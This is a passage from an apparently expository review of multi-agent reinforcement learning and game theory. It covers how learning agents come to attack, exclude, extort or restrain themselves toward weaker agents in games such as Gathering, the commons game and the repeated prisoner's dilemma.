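Agents can divide into a dominant one and a yielding one even if the game has no prize to fight over. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) used Q-learning with neural networks to train two identical agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid. In one version the agents started face to face, and in the other their paths crossed at a right angle. Each agent received a reward for reaching the opposite side, a small penalty for each step and a large penalty for colliding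 with the other.

The agent that found the reward first learned to go straight to its target, and the other learned to step aside or wait. Reddi and Vinnicombe had expected the agents to share the effort of avoiding each other, but the payoffs explain why they did not. An agent does best by going straight if the other gives way, and giving way is better than colliding. If both gave way, one would be making a needless detour.

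The agent that gives way loses little here, since it still reaches its target. But the arrangement works only for that pair. Two agents from different training runs that had both learned to go straight would presumably collide, whereas a rule such as keeping to the right also works between agents that have not trained together.

In both experiments, luck decided which agent yielded because the agents were equally strong. If one were stronger, early fights would probably lead the weaker one to yield. At p = 0.7 in the running example, the weaker agent loses four times as much in an average fight, so its estimate of the value of fighting would fall four times as fast if both agents started with the same estimates. A convention can therefore favour the weaker side only if agents have a cue that does not simply follow strength, such as ownership, and learn to use it before the weaker side gives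 up fighting.

### Fairer conventions

Conventions reliably prevent fights, but they don't guarantee anyone a fair share. A convention is stable if neither side can gain by breaking it alone, and even a party that gets nothing may not gain by resisting. The outcome can be fairer if the favoured role switches between the parties, as it does with the coin toss.

Turn-taking can evolve without a coin toss. In the simulations in *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*, each animal adjusted its behaviour after winning or losing. When the prize was small, some populations evolved to take turns, while others evolved stable dominance relationships. When the prize was large, and the weaker side had the most to gain from taking turns, all populations evolved dominance.

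An outside party can also assign the favoured role. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a mediator chooses a leader among Q-learning agents at every step of Chicken and other games, and success is measured by the welfare of the worst-off agent. The favoured role can then move between agents, but this fairness comes from the mediator's goal, not the agents' own rewards.

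The weaker side can also do better if it has an effective way to refuse. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who rejects a small offer therefore gives up little money but costs the proposer a lot. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes studies in which Q-learning agents arrived at fair divisions without outside pressure, especially if they gave more weight to past experience and future rewards. A subordinate in Chicken Coop has no effective way to refuse, because resisting leaves it 8 points worse off than yielding.

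## How learning agents come to attack and exclude one another

In Chicken Coop, the designers set the payoffs so that both agents lose 10 points in a fight. The apple games from the first section have no such penalty for attacking, and agents also have to learn what their beam is useful for and how to aim it. These games are therefore better for studying when self-interested agents start to attack.

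### Gathering

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps in a game called Gathering. They tried different combinations of how long an apple took to grow back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit twice. They measured aggressiveness as the number of times an agent fired divided by the time both agents were in play. This counts misses as well as hits, so it measures attempts to attack more than harm done.

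Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or when firing at a rival removed it for a long time, and they fired less when apples were plentiful or the rival soon came back. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

An invented example shows why both settings matter. Suppose an agent needs ten steps to chase and hit its rival, and misses half an apple per step while doing so. Once the rival is gone, the agent collects an extra half apple per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the default used by Leibo and colleagues, the agent loses 4.8 apples by chasing. Removing the rival for 25 steps adds about 10 apples, but removing it for 5 steps adds only 2.2. If apples are so plentiful that the agent cannot pick them all anyway, removing the rival gains it nothing.

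At d = 0.9, the attacker gives up 3.3 apples in the same chase, and 25 steps alone are worth only 1.6, so the attack is no longer worthwhile. Leibo and colleagues also found that agents attacked more when they gave more weight to future rewards. Patience led the herder in the first section to spare his goats, but here it favours attack, because the attacker gives up apples during the chase and gains them only afterwards.

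Agents that learned from a larger store of past steps were less aggressive. Leibo and colleagues think the extra experience helped agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim.

### Why longer removal brings more attacks

Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict-cost", and raising it made agents more aggressive. In the hawk-dove game, raising the cost of losing a fight, C, has the opposite effect, because a hawk risks injury by attacking and a dove avoids it by retreating. In Gathering, the cost falls on whoever is hit, which can be a peaceful agent as easily as an aggressive one, and firing does not itself injure the shooter. A longer removal time mainly increases the benefit of shooting first, so it works more like a larger V, the value of the contested resource, than a larger C.

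To estimate the payoffs, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful policies from agents trained in mild settings and aggressive policies from agents trained in harsh ones, then matched them against each other. Most of the settings where individual and joint interests conflicted were prisoner's dilemmas. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do.

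That differs from the running example, in which yielding is the best reply to a fighter. Two aggressive agents in Gathering tend to remove each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples. An agent that never fires doesn't get that time. Submitting is therefore a poor defence here, and a weaker agent that could fire at all would have reason to fire back.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports rewards for a two-agent version of a related game, Harvest. Two agents that left each other alone and let apples grow back earned about 0.3 each per step, while two that stunned each other and stripped the apples earned about 0.06. Some of the difference comes from over-harvesting, so it does not show the effect of fighting alone.

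### Larger networks and the Wolfpack game

As noted in the first section, agents with larger neural networks attacked more in Gathering. But a second game in the same paper, Wolfpack, suggests that more capable agents are not always more ruthless. In Wolfpack, two agents, the wolves, chase a prey. When one wolf touches it, each wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are near. Larger networks led to fewer captures by a lone wolf.

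Leibo and colleagues explain both results by which policy is harder to learn. In Gathering, the harder policy is hitting a rival. In Wolfpack, it is hunting together, because that takes coordination and hunting alone does not. Some wolves learned to find each other before hunting together, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner. In both games, a larger network helped agents learn the harder policy.

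Wolfpack provides little evidence about whether agents spare the weak, since neither wolf can harm the other and each gains from the other's presence. But it suggests that capability alone does not determine how agents treat each other. In a game where attacking is rewarded and takes skill, more capable agents are likely to attack more.

### Twelve agents and a shared resource

Perolat and colleagues used twelve agents instead of two in their commons game, and made the apples' regrowth depend on how many were left. An empty spot with more than four apples within two squares has a 10% chance per step of growing a new one. With only one or two apples nearby, the chance falls to 1%. With none nearby, nothing grows there until the game resets. One hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps.

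An agent playing alone learned to pick apples slowly enough to keep them growing. Twelve agents learning together went through three phases:

- **Naivety**, up to about episode 900. The agents learned to find apples and gave up using the beam. Apples stayed plentiful.
- **Tragedy**, from about episode 900 to 1,500. The agents had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
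- **Maturity**, from about episode 1,500. Agents discovered that when apples were scarce, hitting a rival left more for themselves. They then learned to do so when apples were less scarce too. The peace score fell steadily, while the total harvest recovered and slightly passed its original level.

The harvest rose as peace declined because agents that are out of the game cannot pick apples, so the others can harvest with less risk of exhausting the supply. Keeping one agent out for a whole 1,000-step episode takes 40 hits. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam to check this explanation, agents often used up the apples before the end of the episode.

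So the agents were more peaceful when they were ruining the resource than when they were preserving it. The later recovery came from keeping some competitors away and did not require any agent to hold back for another's sake.

The third phase may also depend on the learning algorithm. Perolat and colleagues used Q-learning with neural networks, and *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* reproduced their result with the same method. But five agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly from recent experience, were still over-harvesting after prolonged training, so conflict does not reliably preserve a shared resource.

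### One armed agent among eleven others

Perolat and colleagues also gave a beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent did not hold back, and under contest theory it had no reason to, because it could not lose a fight.

The armed agent learned to guard a territory. In one typical episode, it held the lower left corner and fired at agents that entered. Across repeated runs, the armed agents moved over a smaller area than the unarmed ones and collected more apples. Inside its territory, the armed agent kept the apples growing, because any it left would still be there for it later. The unarmed agents had most of the map but generally stripped it of apples.

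The armed agent may have taken only as much ground as was worth defending, so the size of its territory is not evidence of generosity. An intruder that it hits returns after 25 steps, and a larger territory would mean more time spent chasing intruders and less spent picking apples. Lengthening the removal time would test this explanation. If the territory then grew, limited reach would explain why the others had anything left.

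The gap in earnings also overstates how much the armed agent took from the others. Unarmed agents depleted the apples even when no agent had a beam, so they were partly responsible for their own low earnings. Exclusion presumably worsened the depletion by crowding eleven agents into the remaining area.

Perolat and colleagues then compared groups with different numbers of armed agents. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent that used the beam earned more than one that did not, whatever the others did. The only equilibrium was therefore for all twelve to use it, although the group earned most when only five did.

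In this comparison, once more than five agents were unarmed, disarming one more helped those that still had a beam but hurt those without one, probably because armed agents also remove each other, which leaves more apples for the rest.

An agent can also exclude others when it is not the only one with a beam, if the map makes a region easy to guard. Perolat and colleagues built maps with four walled regions. When each region had one entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. On a map where one region was richer than the others, the other agents never caught up. When there were no walls, or each region had several entrances, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

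### Varying the gap in strength

The single-beam experiment compares agents with complete power to agents with none. Fewer experiments test intermediate gaps in power. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained groups of ten agents in Harvest, a version of the commons game, giving five an ordinary beam and five a wider one. Agents trained to maximize only their own reward often came into conflict, and those with the wider beam attacked more effectively. The advantage did not lead to restraint, but the study tested only one size of advantage.

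In another version, half the agents got a reward of 0.5 per apple and the rest got 1.5. The low-reward agents fired more. The desperado effect can't explain this, though it looks similar, because scaling down all of an agent's rewards by the same factor does not change which policy is best for it. The extra aggression must have come from the learning process or from how the high-reward agents behaved.

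Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the bullies*, did vary the gap gradually, though with much simpler learners. They extended the host-and-visitor model from the previous section by ranking the agents. When two hawks met, the higher-ranked one received f and the other received the worst payoff. Foley and colleagues varied f from 0, where rank made no difference, to 1, where the stronger agent lost nothing by fighting.

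In the main runs, a dove got 0.4 against a hawk and 0.6 against another dove, while a hawk got 1 against a dove. The top-ranked agent can expect f from fighting a hawk and 0.4 from yielding to it, so once f exceeds 0.4, fighting is better against every opponent. In the simulations, the top-ranked agent stopped following the group's convention at exactly this point and fought everyone, as host and as visitor.

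What happened to the rest depended on whether agents could choose whom to visit:

| | Agents meet at random | Agents choose whom to visit |
|---|---|---|
| **f below 0.4** | All follow a convention | All follow a convention |
| **f just above 0.4** | The top agents always fight, and the rest keep the convention | The same |
| **f above about 0.7** | The top half always fight and the bottom half always yield | Most keep the convention, and at most about 20% always fight |

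When agents could choose their partners, they learned to visit those they outranked and avoid bullies. The top agent ended up with no visitors, while even the lowest-ranked agent could find hosts that yielded to it. Foley and colleagues also ran a version in which agents that earned more rose in rank. Popular agents then became powerful and aggressive, lost their visitors and eventually their power, so no agent stayed on top permanently.

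Weaker agents gained some protection by avoiding strong ones, much as weaker animals do, but the strong agents showed no restraint and attacked as soon as attacking benefited them. The protection is incomplete because an agent in this model can decline to visit a bully but cannot refuse a visit from one. In the commons game, an unarmed agent that kept away from the guarded territory also had to give up the apples inside it.

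No one seems to have run a similar experiment with agents that must learn to move, aim and harvest, varying the gap between them from slight to overwhelming. Perolat and colleagues mixed fast agents with slow ones, and large networks with small ones. They compared average earnings but did not report who attacked whom.

### When attacks are meant to punish

An attack can also protect others if it drives off an agent that is ruining a shared resource. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) looked for this in Harvest. The study placed agents in social networks and added the rewards of certain connected agents to each agent's own. An agent lost 1 point for firing and 50 for being hit, while agents without such a network averaged only about 48 points in an entire episode.

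When agents cared about all their direct neighbours, the best-connected agents usually began among the least aggressive, later fired far more, and then settled at a lower level that was still high for the group. In a wheel-shaped network of five agents, the central agent's average shot count rose from 1.2 to 46, then fell to 17, when the others' counts were between 3 and 13. The best-connected agents also tended to collect the fewest apples.

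Gao and Ventresca conclude that these agents were sacrificing their own harvest to punish over-harvesters. This fits the agents' low earnings, but the study lists counts of shots and apples, not whom each shot hit. In a star-shaped network, the central agent learned to police the others in only two of five runs. In the other three, agents at the edge fired indiscriminately to get apples for themselves, and the group's total reward was the lowest of any network. Agents used the same beam for policing and for taking apples, so shot counts cannot distinguish the two.

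Agents that care only about their own reward seldom learn to punish on their own. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) let agents fine each other in four games, with the punisher losing as much as the agent it fined. In one game, Foraging, some of the twelve agents can pick a forbidden berry worth 4 points instead of an ordinary one worth 3, but doing so permanently cuts the value of ordinary berries to 1. Under standard independent learning, these agents kept picking the forbidden berries, and the others never learned to stop them.

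Tang and colleagues got the special agents to stop with a method in which each agent learns to predict which actions by others would hurt it most. A fixed formula then sets the fine, and reduces the chance of fining when earlier fines have not worked. The designers built this rule in, so the agents did not discover for themselves that punishing was worthwhile. Without such a rule, an agent that gives up reward to fine another benefits only if the target changes its behaviour, and it shares that benefit with everyone else. In Gathering, a hit benefits the attacker even if the target learns nothing, because the attacker gets the apples while its rival is away.

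### What makes attacking pay

Scarcity has the most direct support as a cause of attacks, since Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples regrew while keeping the rest of the game the same. It may matter more for starting conflict than for sustaining it. In the commons game, agents first learned to attack when apples were very scarce, but later attacked when apples were more plentiful too. Making resources plentiful again might therefore not immediately stop agents that have already learned to attack.

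The evidence that agents learn to attack only when they lose little by it comes mostly from comparing different games. In Gathering and the commons game, attackers lose only a little time. In the crossing game that Reddi and Vinnicombe studied, both agents lost a lot if they collided, and one of them learned to give way. But the games also differ in other ways. A cleaner test would modify Gathering so that attacking injures the attacker, then increase the injury step by step. Contest theory predicts that agents would then attack less, at least when they are evenly matched.

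A third condition is that an attack removes the rival. Leibo and colleagues' results on removal time support this, and so does *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025). In its simulated ecology, one attack at full strength killed any agent within range. When the researchers halved the damage, agents attacked much less often, each attack was less likely to kill, and the population grew. Cutting the damage to a quarter made little further difference. Every agent's strength changed together, so the experiment tests the effect of making attacks weaker, not how a strong agent treats a weak one.

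In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a hit only moves the rival to a random starting place. In Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if agents keep a river clean, agents fired less as training went on under every algorithm the researchers used. But agents in Cleanup may have another reason to leave a rival in play, because it can help clean the river.

An agent may still attack a partner that is useful to it. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) used a simplified version of Cleanup and paired a PPO agent with one that could switch between cooperating and defecting. The switching agent made about 12,000 successful hits over training, compared with about 3,300 when agents trained by its own method played each other. Firing the beam was one of its main ways of defecting against the PPO agent. The pair still earned more combined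 reward than two PPO agents did.

The lone armed agent in the commons game met all three conditions: apples could run out, firing had little downside, and each hit removed an intruder. It also faced no retaliation, since none of the other eleven agents could fire.

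## Restraint that rests on retaliation

Unlike the unarmed agents in the commons game, a weaker party that can do some harm may be able to protect itself if it meets the stronger party repeatedly, because it can respond in later rounds to how it was treated.

### How much harm the weaker side must be able to do

Suppose the stronger side can gain g in each round by taking something from the weaker side. After the first taking, the weaker side retaliates in every later round, and each time this costs the stronger side L. If the stronger side goes on taking anyway, its total gain compared with always holding back is

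g + (g − L)(d + d² + …) = g + (g − L)d/(1 − d).

This is zero or less only if

L ≥ g/d.

When g = 2, L must reach 2.22 if d = 0.9 and 4 if d = 0.5. More patience lowers the required L, but never below g, because the stronger side still gains overall in every later round if L is smaller than g.

If the weaker side retaliates once for each taking instead of forever, the stronger side gains g now and loses L one round later, which leads to the same condition. Delay matters more, since L must reach 5.74 if the retaliation comes ten rounds after the taking.

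In the running example, suppose the two sides normally split the resource equally, so the stronger side gains 1 by taking all of it. If the weaker side then fights in every later round, the stronger side gets pV − (1 − p)C per round instead of V, so L is 12(1 − p). At d = 0.9, L must be at least 1.11, so the threat of endless fighting can protect an equal split for p up to about 0.91, compared with 0.83 in a single contest.

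But retaliating also hurts the weaker side. At p = 0.9 it loses 8.8 in an average fight, while it loses nothing by yielding. Fighting back makes sense only if it restores the split. If one fight restored the split for good, the weaker side's later shares would be worth 9, for a net gain of 0.2. If it took two fights, the weaker side would end up 8.6 worse off than if it had submitted. A stronger side that knows this can take the resource and wait for the resistance to stop.

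Game theorists call a threat credible if the party making it would still want to carry it out when the time came. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if every party would still want to follow its strategy after any possible course of events, including those that never happen. A much weaker party can seldom credibly threaten to fight, but it may be able to credibly threaten to withhold help, because doing so can leave it little worse off.

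### Tit-for-tat and extortion

Researchers usually study this kind of retaliation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one common version, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Each player therefore gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets −1 and the other gets 2.

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player that always defects against it gets 2 in the first round and 0 in every later round, while a player that always cooperates gets 1 in every round. Here g is 1 and L is 2, so tit-for-tat sustains cooperation if d is at least 0.5. Retaliation also requires no immediate sacrifice, since a player gets 1 more by defecting against a defector than by cooperating.

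A player can use the same method to exploit a partner. In 2012, Press and Dyson described strategies that reward cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile. The simplest never cooperate after a defection and cooperate only sometimes after cooperation. The table shows the average payoffs when the partner always cooperates.

| Share of cooperation returned | Own payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
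| **100% (tit-for-tat)** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **80%** | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| **71%** | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| **51%** | 1.49 | 0.02 |

In every row the partner still does best by cooperating, because it would get 0 if it always defected. Below 50%, cooperating would leave the partner with a loss. Game theorists call the unequal versions extortion.

### Agents that anticipate learning

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) studied whether trained agents would discover extortion. They paired independent learners, which they call naive, with learning-aware agents. A learning-aware agent maximises its reward over a long stretch of play in which its partner's policy changes several times, so it can benefit from influencing what the partner learns.

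The learning-aware agents learned to extort the naive ones, even when they started out always defecting. Their final policies closely resembled the strategies that Press and Dyson described. Extortion works on a naive learner because it cooperates more whenever doing so raises its own reward, however unequal the result, and never refuses a small return to get a larger one later. In a version with neural networks, the learning-aware agents first drew their partners into cooperating and then exploited them toward the end of the sequence, when little future cooperation was left to lose.

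When Meulemans and colleagues trained two extortionate agents against each other, both became cooperative. An extortioner returns more than half of the cooperation it receives, so its partner gains by cooperating more. When both agents are extortioners, each has this incentive.

Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents also became cooperative, although groups of only learning-aware agents ended in mutual defection. In the mixed groups, the learning-aware agents learned from encounters with naive learners that they benefited from rewarding cooperation, which moved them from constant defection to extortion. Encounters with each other then moved them from extortion to cooperation. Without naive partners, they never saw another agent's policy change in response to their own behaviour, so they could not learn the benefit of rewarding cooperation.

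In the neural-network version, learning-aware agents cooperated with one another but kept extorting naive partners, so they had not acquired a general habit of treating others fairly. They had to infer which kind of partner they faced from how it behaved.

The same pattern appeared in a small two-player version of Cleanup, the river-cleaning game from the previous section. Learning-aware agents got naive partners to fire less often and to do more than their share of the cleaning. The naive agents still earned more than they did with partners trained by other methods.

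In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without building in any awareness that partners learn. Their agents played half of their 100-round games against each other and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. Since they didn't know whom they were facing, they learned to identify a partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it. This made them open to extortion, and mutual pressure to extort again led to cooperation. When the agents knew whom they faced, or trained only with each other, they ended up defecting.

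In the part of this study that bears more directly on unequal parties, Weis and colleagues froze an agent that could still adapt within a game and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first. Cooperation appeared only when both agents had learned to extort and both could keep learning.

Even equal learners can end up in an unequal relationship. In *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019) modelled two players with the same payoffs and learning rule. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, some pairs settled into a stable state in which one player cooperated more and earned less than the other, even though it had adjusted its strategy to raise its own payoff. Small differences in starting strategies could decide whether a pair reached cooperation, defection or exploitation. With the payoffs that Meulemans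 and colleagues used, the model allows only full cooperation or full defection, so this kind of exploitation depends on the payoffs.

### People who refuse an unfair share

People are harder to extort than naive learners are. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which participants who faced an extortionate strategy refused to cooperate fully. Their refusal reduced their own earnings but reduced the extortioner's more, and extortion ended up earning less than generosity.

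Such refusals work less well against someone who can find another partner. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, had one person in each group play a 60-round prisoner's dilemma with two others at once. In some groups, this person could replace one partner every ten rounds with a third player waiting to join, and the replaced player earned nothing for at least ten rounds. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 became extortioners, compared with 1 of the 17 without it.

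The extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1 cents. In groups where the powerful player didn't extort, both sides earned 22.1 cents. The few who tried to resist an extortioner usually soon lost their place. Hilbe and colleagues report that a slight majority of the powerful players did not exploit their position. The rules did not require this, so concern for fairness probably played a part. An agent trained only on its own reward would lack that concern.

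Giving players a separate means of punishment may not help either. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment with strong and weak players and found that defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated. Adding punishment brought no further benefit and sometimes provoked retaliation.

### When selfish learners arrive at tit-for-tat

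*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, October 2026) presents a theorem on when a whole population of selfish learners will reach tit-for-tat. These are gradient learners, which repeatedly change their strategy a little in whatever direction raises their payoff fastest. Each strategy consists of two probabilities: the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperates, called reciprocity, and the chance of cooperating after the partner defects, called forgiveness. Reciprocity minus forgiveness, written s, is close to 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player that always defects.

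Let cooperation cost c and give the partner b. If a player cooperates once more, it pays c, and its partner becomes more likely to cooperate by s, which is worth bs. Cooperating more therefore pays only if

s > c/b.

This is the earlier condition on retaliation in another form. A player who defects gains c (g in the earlier condition) and loses bs (L). The model weights all future rounds equally, so d is effectively 1.

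The theorem applies once all players' forgiveness has fallen to its minimum, which happened at some point in all of the simulations. It gives one condition that guarantees tit-for-tat and another that guarantees constant defection. If the average of (bs − c)(s + 1) across the population is positive, and forgiveness stays at its minimum, every player reaches tit-for-tat in a finite number of steps. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the expression is about 1 for a tit-for-tat player and −0.5 for a constant defector. In a population of only these two types, just over a third would have to play tit-for-tat for the average to be positive.

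The condition for constant defection is much stricter. The same sum must be negative even when each player with s above c/b is given the largest influence it could have on any other player. This influence is very large for a near-perfect reciprocator. In the main simulations, where players make errors 0.1% of the time, a single tit-for-tat player among 2,500 would be enough to break the condition. The theorem therefore doesn't determine the outcome for a wide range of populations, including both populations in the main simulations at the point when forgiveness reached its minimum.

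The outcome depended on how much the players' learning speeds differed. When everyone learned at the same speed, the population ended in constant defection. When speeds varied, some slow learners still reciprocated after forgiveness had collapsed, which gave the others a reason to start cooperating again. That population then moved beyond tit-for-tat to a more forgiving version, which overlooks about half of all defections at these payoffs. After a random disturbance, populations with varied speeds recovered in all 500 test runs, while populations with uniform speeds never did.

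All players in this model have the same b and c. If a weaker party's cooperation were worth less than c to a stronger one, bs would be below c even if the weaker party played perfect tit-for-tat, and the stronger party would have no reason to cooperate in return.

### Restraint without a credible threat

The models so far explain when retaliation would be enough to sustain restraint, but they don't show that agents that hold back are responding to a credible threat. In November 2026, van Elteren and Kleshnina tested this in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, using agents that could veto each other's proposals.

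In their main experiments, two learners took turns making either a modest or a demanding proposal. The other learner could support it, stand aside or veto it. Vetoing a demanding proposal gave the responder 0.15 more in that round than standing aside. In normal play, such a veto led to a round where only the modest proposal was available, and further vetoes could lead to a punishment phase. Each time a proposal passed during punishment, the pair had a 65% chance of returning to normal play.

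van Elteren and Kleshnina define restraint as standing aside when a veto would bring an immediate gain G but cost at least as much later:

0 < G ≤ βL.

L is the total later loss, not the loss per round, and β is the discount factor times the chance that another round follows.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina trained 1,000 pairs of learners for two million rounds each in a setting where another round almost always followed. By the end, proposals passed in 95.1% of rounds, and in 74% of pairs both learners had a rule of standing aside on demanding proposals in normal play. The researchers then checked whether either learner could gain by departing from its rules. In 88.9% of pairs, neither could do so in any situation that the pair's own rules would lead to from normal play. Across every possible situation, this was true of only 0.3% of pairs, so in nearly all pairs the rules did not form a credible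 system of threats.

The failures mostly concerned situations the learners had rarely met. Punishment took up only 0.1% of the final rounds, so the learners seldom corrected mistaken estimates of what to do there. The result also depended on the learners' initial estimates. When they started with optimistic estimates of every action's value, which encourages them to try more options, proposals passed less often (in 76.6% of rounds), but 38 to 39% of pairs passed the full check.

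The threat of retaliation can lose credibility when another round is too likely. If both learners follow a rule of standing aside in normal play and vetoing demanding proposals during punishment, the rule is credible only when the chance of another round is between about 22% and 34%. Below that range, a learner gains by vetoing in normal play, and above it, a learner would rather let a proposal pass and return to normal play than keep punishing. Learners did not find the rule in any of 900 runs inside this range, and all 600 pairs that started with it abandoned it within 300 rounds.

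A credible arrangement exists for longer futures, but it is lopsided. During punishment, one learner keeps making demanding proposals and vetoes the other's, while the other makes modest proposals and gives way. The first learner loses nothing by punishing, so its threat is believable. Some trained pairs came to resemble this arrangement. In the setting with the longest future, 75 pairs did, but none of them passed the full check.

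Agreement can also remain as frequent when the threat of retaliation weakens. After the researchers imposed 100 disputes, 18.6% of learners still had a rule of vetoing the kind of proposal they themselves made during punishment, compared with 38.8% of learners without those disputes. In both groups, a proposal passed with someone standing aside in 83.6% of rounds.

This behaviour fits the first half of the definition used here. A learner that stands aside on a demanding proposal gives up 0.15 it could have had at once, which is restraint whether or not a credible threat lies behind it. But the learners had equal payoffs and equal veto power, so neither was the weaker party. The experiment shows that restraint between equals can persist without a credible threat, but it does not directly test how a learner with the only veto would behave.

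Calvano and colleagues found similar behavior in simulated sellers. Two Q-learning agents setting prices learned to keep them high, and if one cut its price, the other cut too before both returned to the old level. The researchers interpreted this as a learned punishment for undercutting. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) accepts this view and proposes to prevent collusion by disrupting the punishments.

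Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs, then stopped the learning and examined the finished policies. A price cut lasting one period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as it would have to be for punishment to deter it. But a seller's best possible departure from its learned policy raised its profit by 17.5% on average. Sellers also cut their prices when their partner raised its price, which makes little sense as a punishment for undercutting. When the researchers matched sellers with partners from other training runs, most of the coordination disappeared.

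Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the sellers keep prices high because they never try the profitable departure. This is good evidence that not every response that looks like retaliation is a deterrent. It also means such restraint could end if a seller explored more widely or met a partner it had not trained with.

### Those who can neither hurt nor help

A weaker party can be worth sparing because it will be useful later, even if it never retaliates. *Generosity, Selfishness and Exploitation as Optimal Greedy Strategies for Resource Sharing* (Mazzolini and Celani, 2019) studies this in a model based on vampire bats, which feed roostmates that failed to find blood. In each round, one of two animals gathers food and decides whether to split it equally or keep more. An animal that gets less than half becomes exhausted and will gather nothing if its turn comes next. Each animal cares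 only about its own food and does not remember how the other has behaved.

Suppose the gatherer can keep all the food, and its partner would share when its own turn came. Under the rules of the model, sharing then pays if

d ≥ 1/(2 − w),

where w is the chance that the same animal gathers again next time. If the two gather equally often, d must be at least 0.67. An animal that gathers nine times in ten shares only if d is at least 0.91, and one that always gathers never shares. Mazzolini and Celani also found conditions under which the more frequent gatherer keeps the larger part while the other still shares.

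Reciprocity therefore protects parties that can impose a large enough loss on the stronger side, or whose help the stronger side will need. It does not protect the unarmed agents in the commons game, which could neither impose such a loss nor provide needed help. It also gives little protection to a party whose only means of retaliation would hurt it more than submitting would, unless someone else punishes the stronger side on its behalf.

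Restraint that rests on retaliation can harm those who cannot retaliate. When two sellers stop undercutting each other, their customers pay higher prices and have no move in the game. van Elteren and Kleshnina describe a real case from the Antarctic Treaty, under which any member with a vote can block a decision. In 2022, all but one member of the treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for the emperor penguin. The single objection blocked it, and the species still lacked that protection in 2026. The veto protects members from each other but does not protect the penguins, which have no veto and nothing to withhold.

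A party protected by reciprocity can also lose that protection without changing its behavior. In the running example, the threat of fighting can support an equal split at p = 0.9, where L is 1.2. If the stronger side grows until p is 0.95, L falls to 0.6, which is less than the stronger side gains by taking everything. Even a perfectly patient agent would then do better to take everything.

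## Protection by third parties and by the chance of being weaker later

A weaker party that cannot retaliate may still be safe if others punish its attackers. Suppose bystanders catch an attacker with probability q and fine it F. An attack that gains g is then not worthwhile if qF is larger than g. This condition does not depend on the victim's strength, so in principle a fine could protect even the unarmed agents in the commons game.

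Bystanders can also fight alongside the victim. If fighting abilities simply add up, an attacker nine times as able as anyone else has p = 0.9 against a lone victim, but 0.82 against a victim with one ally. In the running example, an attack isn't worthwhile when p is below 0.83, so one ally is enough. Against an attacker 99 times as able, the defending side would need 20 members. But an ally has little reason to help, because two defenders would still lose 82% of their fights with the first attacker, and the ally gets none of the resource even if they win.

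### Reputations and alliances

An agent may fight because winning in front of witnesses makes it look tough. Patrzyk and Takáč (2017), in *Cooperation Via Intimidation*, simulated this with agents that differ in strength. In each round a fifth of the agents pair off at random to play the prisoner's dilemma, and eight others watch each pair. An agent usually cooperates if it seems weaker than its partner and defects if it seems stronger. It may then attack its partner. Pacifists never attack, avengers attack partners that defected, bullies attack partners that cooperated, and harassers attack anyone. The loser of a fight and all the witnesses remember the winner and overestimate its strength from then on. After 200 rounds a new generation inherits the more successful strategies.

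Every run started with only pacifists. Harassers did best in all conditions, though in groups of 500 they coexisted with bullies. Picking on the weak succeeds under these rules because cooperators are mostly the weaker agents, and beating them is an easy way to earn a reputation. Avengers leave cooperators alone, so they don't earn a reputation this way.

In one run with a small group of 50 agents, both sides still cooperated in 75% of the final games, compared with about 20% when Patrzyk and Takáč switched off the effect of reputation. But the stronger agent cooperated only when it wrongly believed it was the weaker one, so this was not restraint. An agent also had to win a fight to look tough, which the weakest can seldom do. In a run with 500 agents, most partners were strangers, and the stronger agent exploited the weaker in 59% of games. Fights were about equally rare in both runs, so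 counting them would not have shown this difference.

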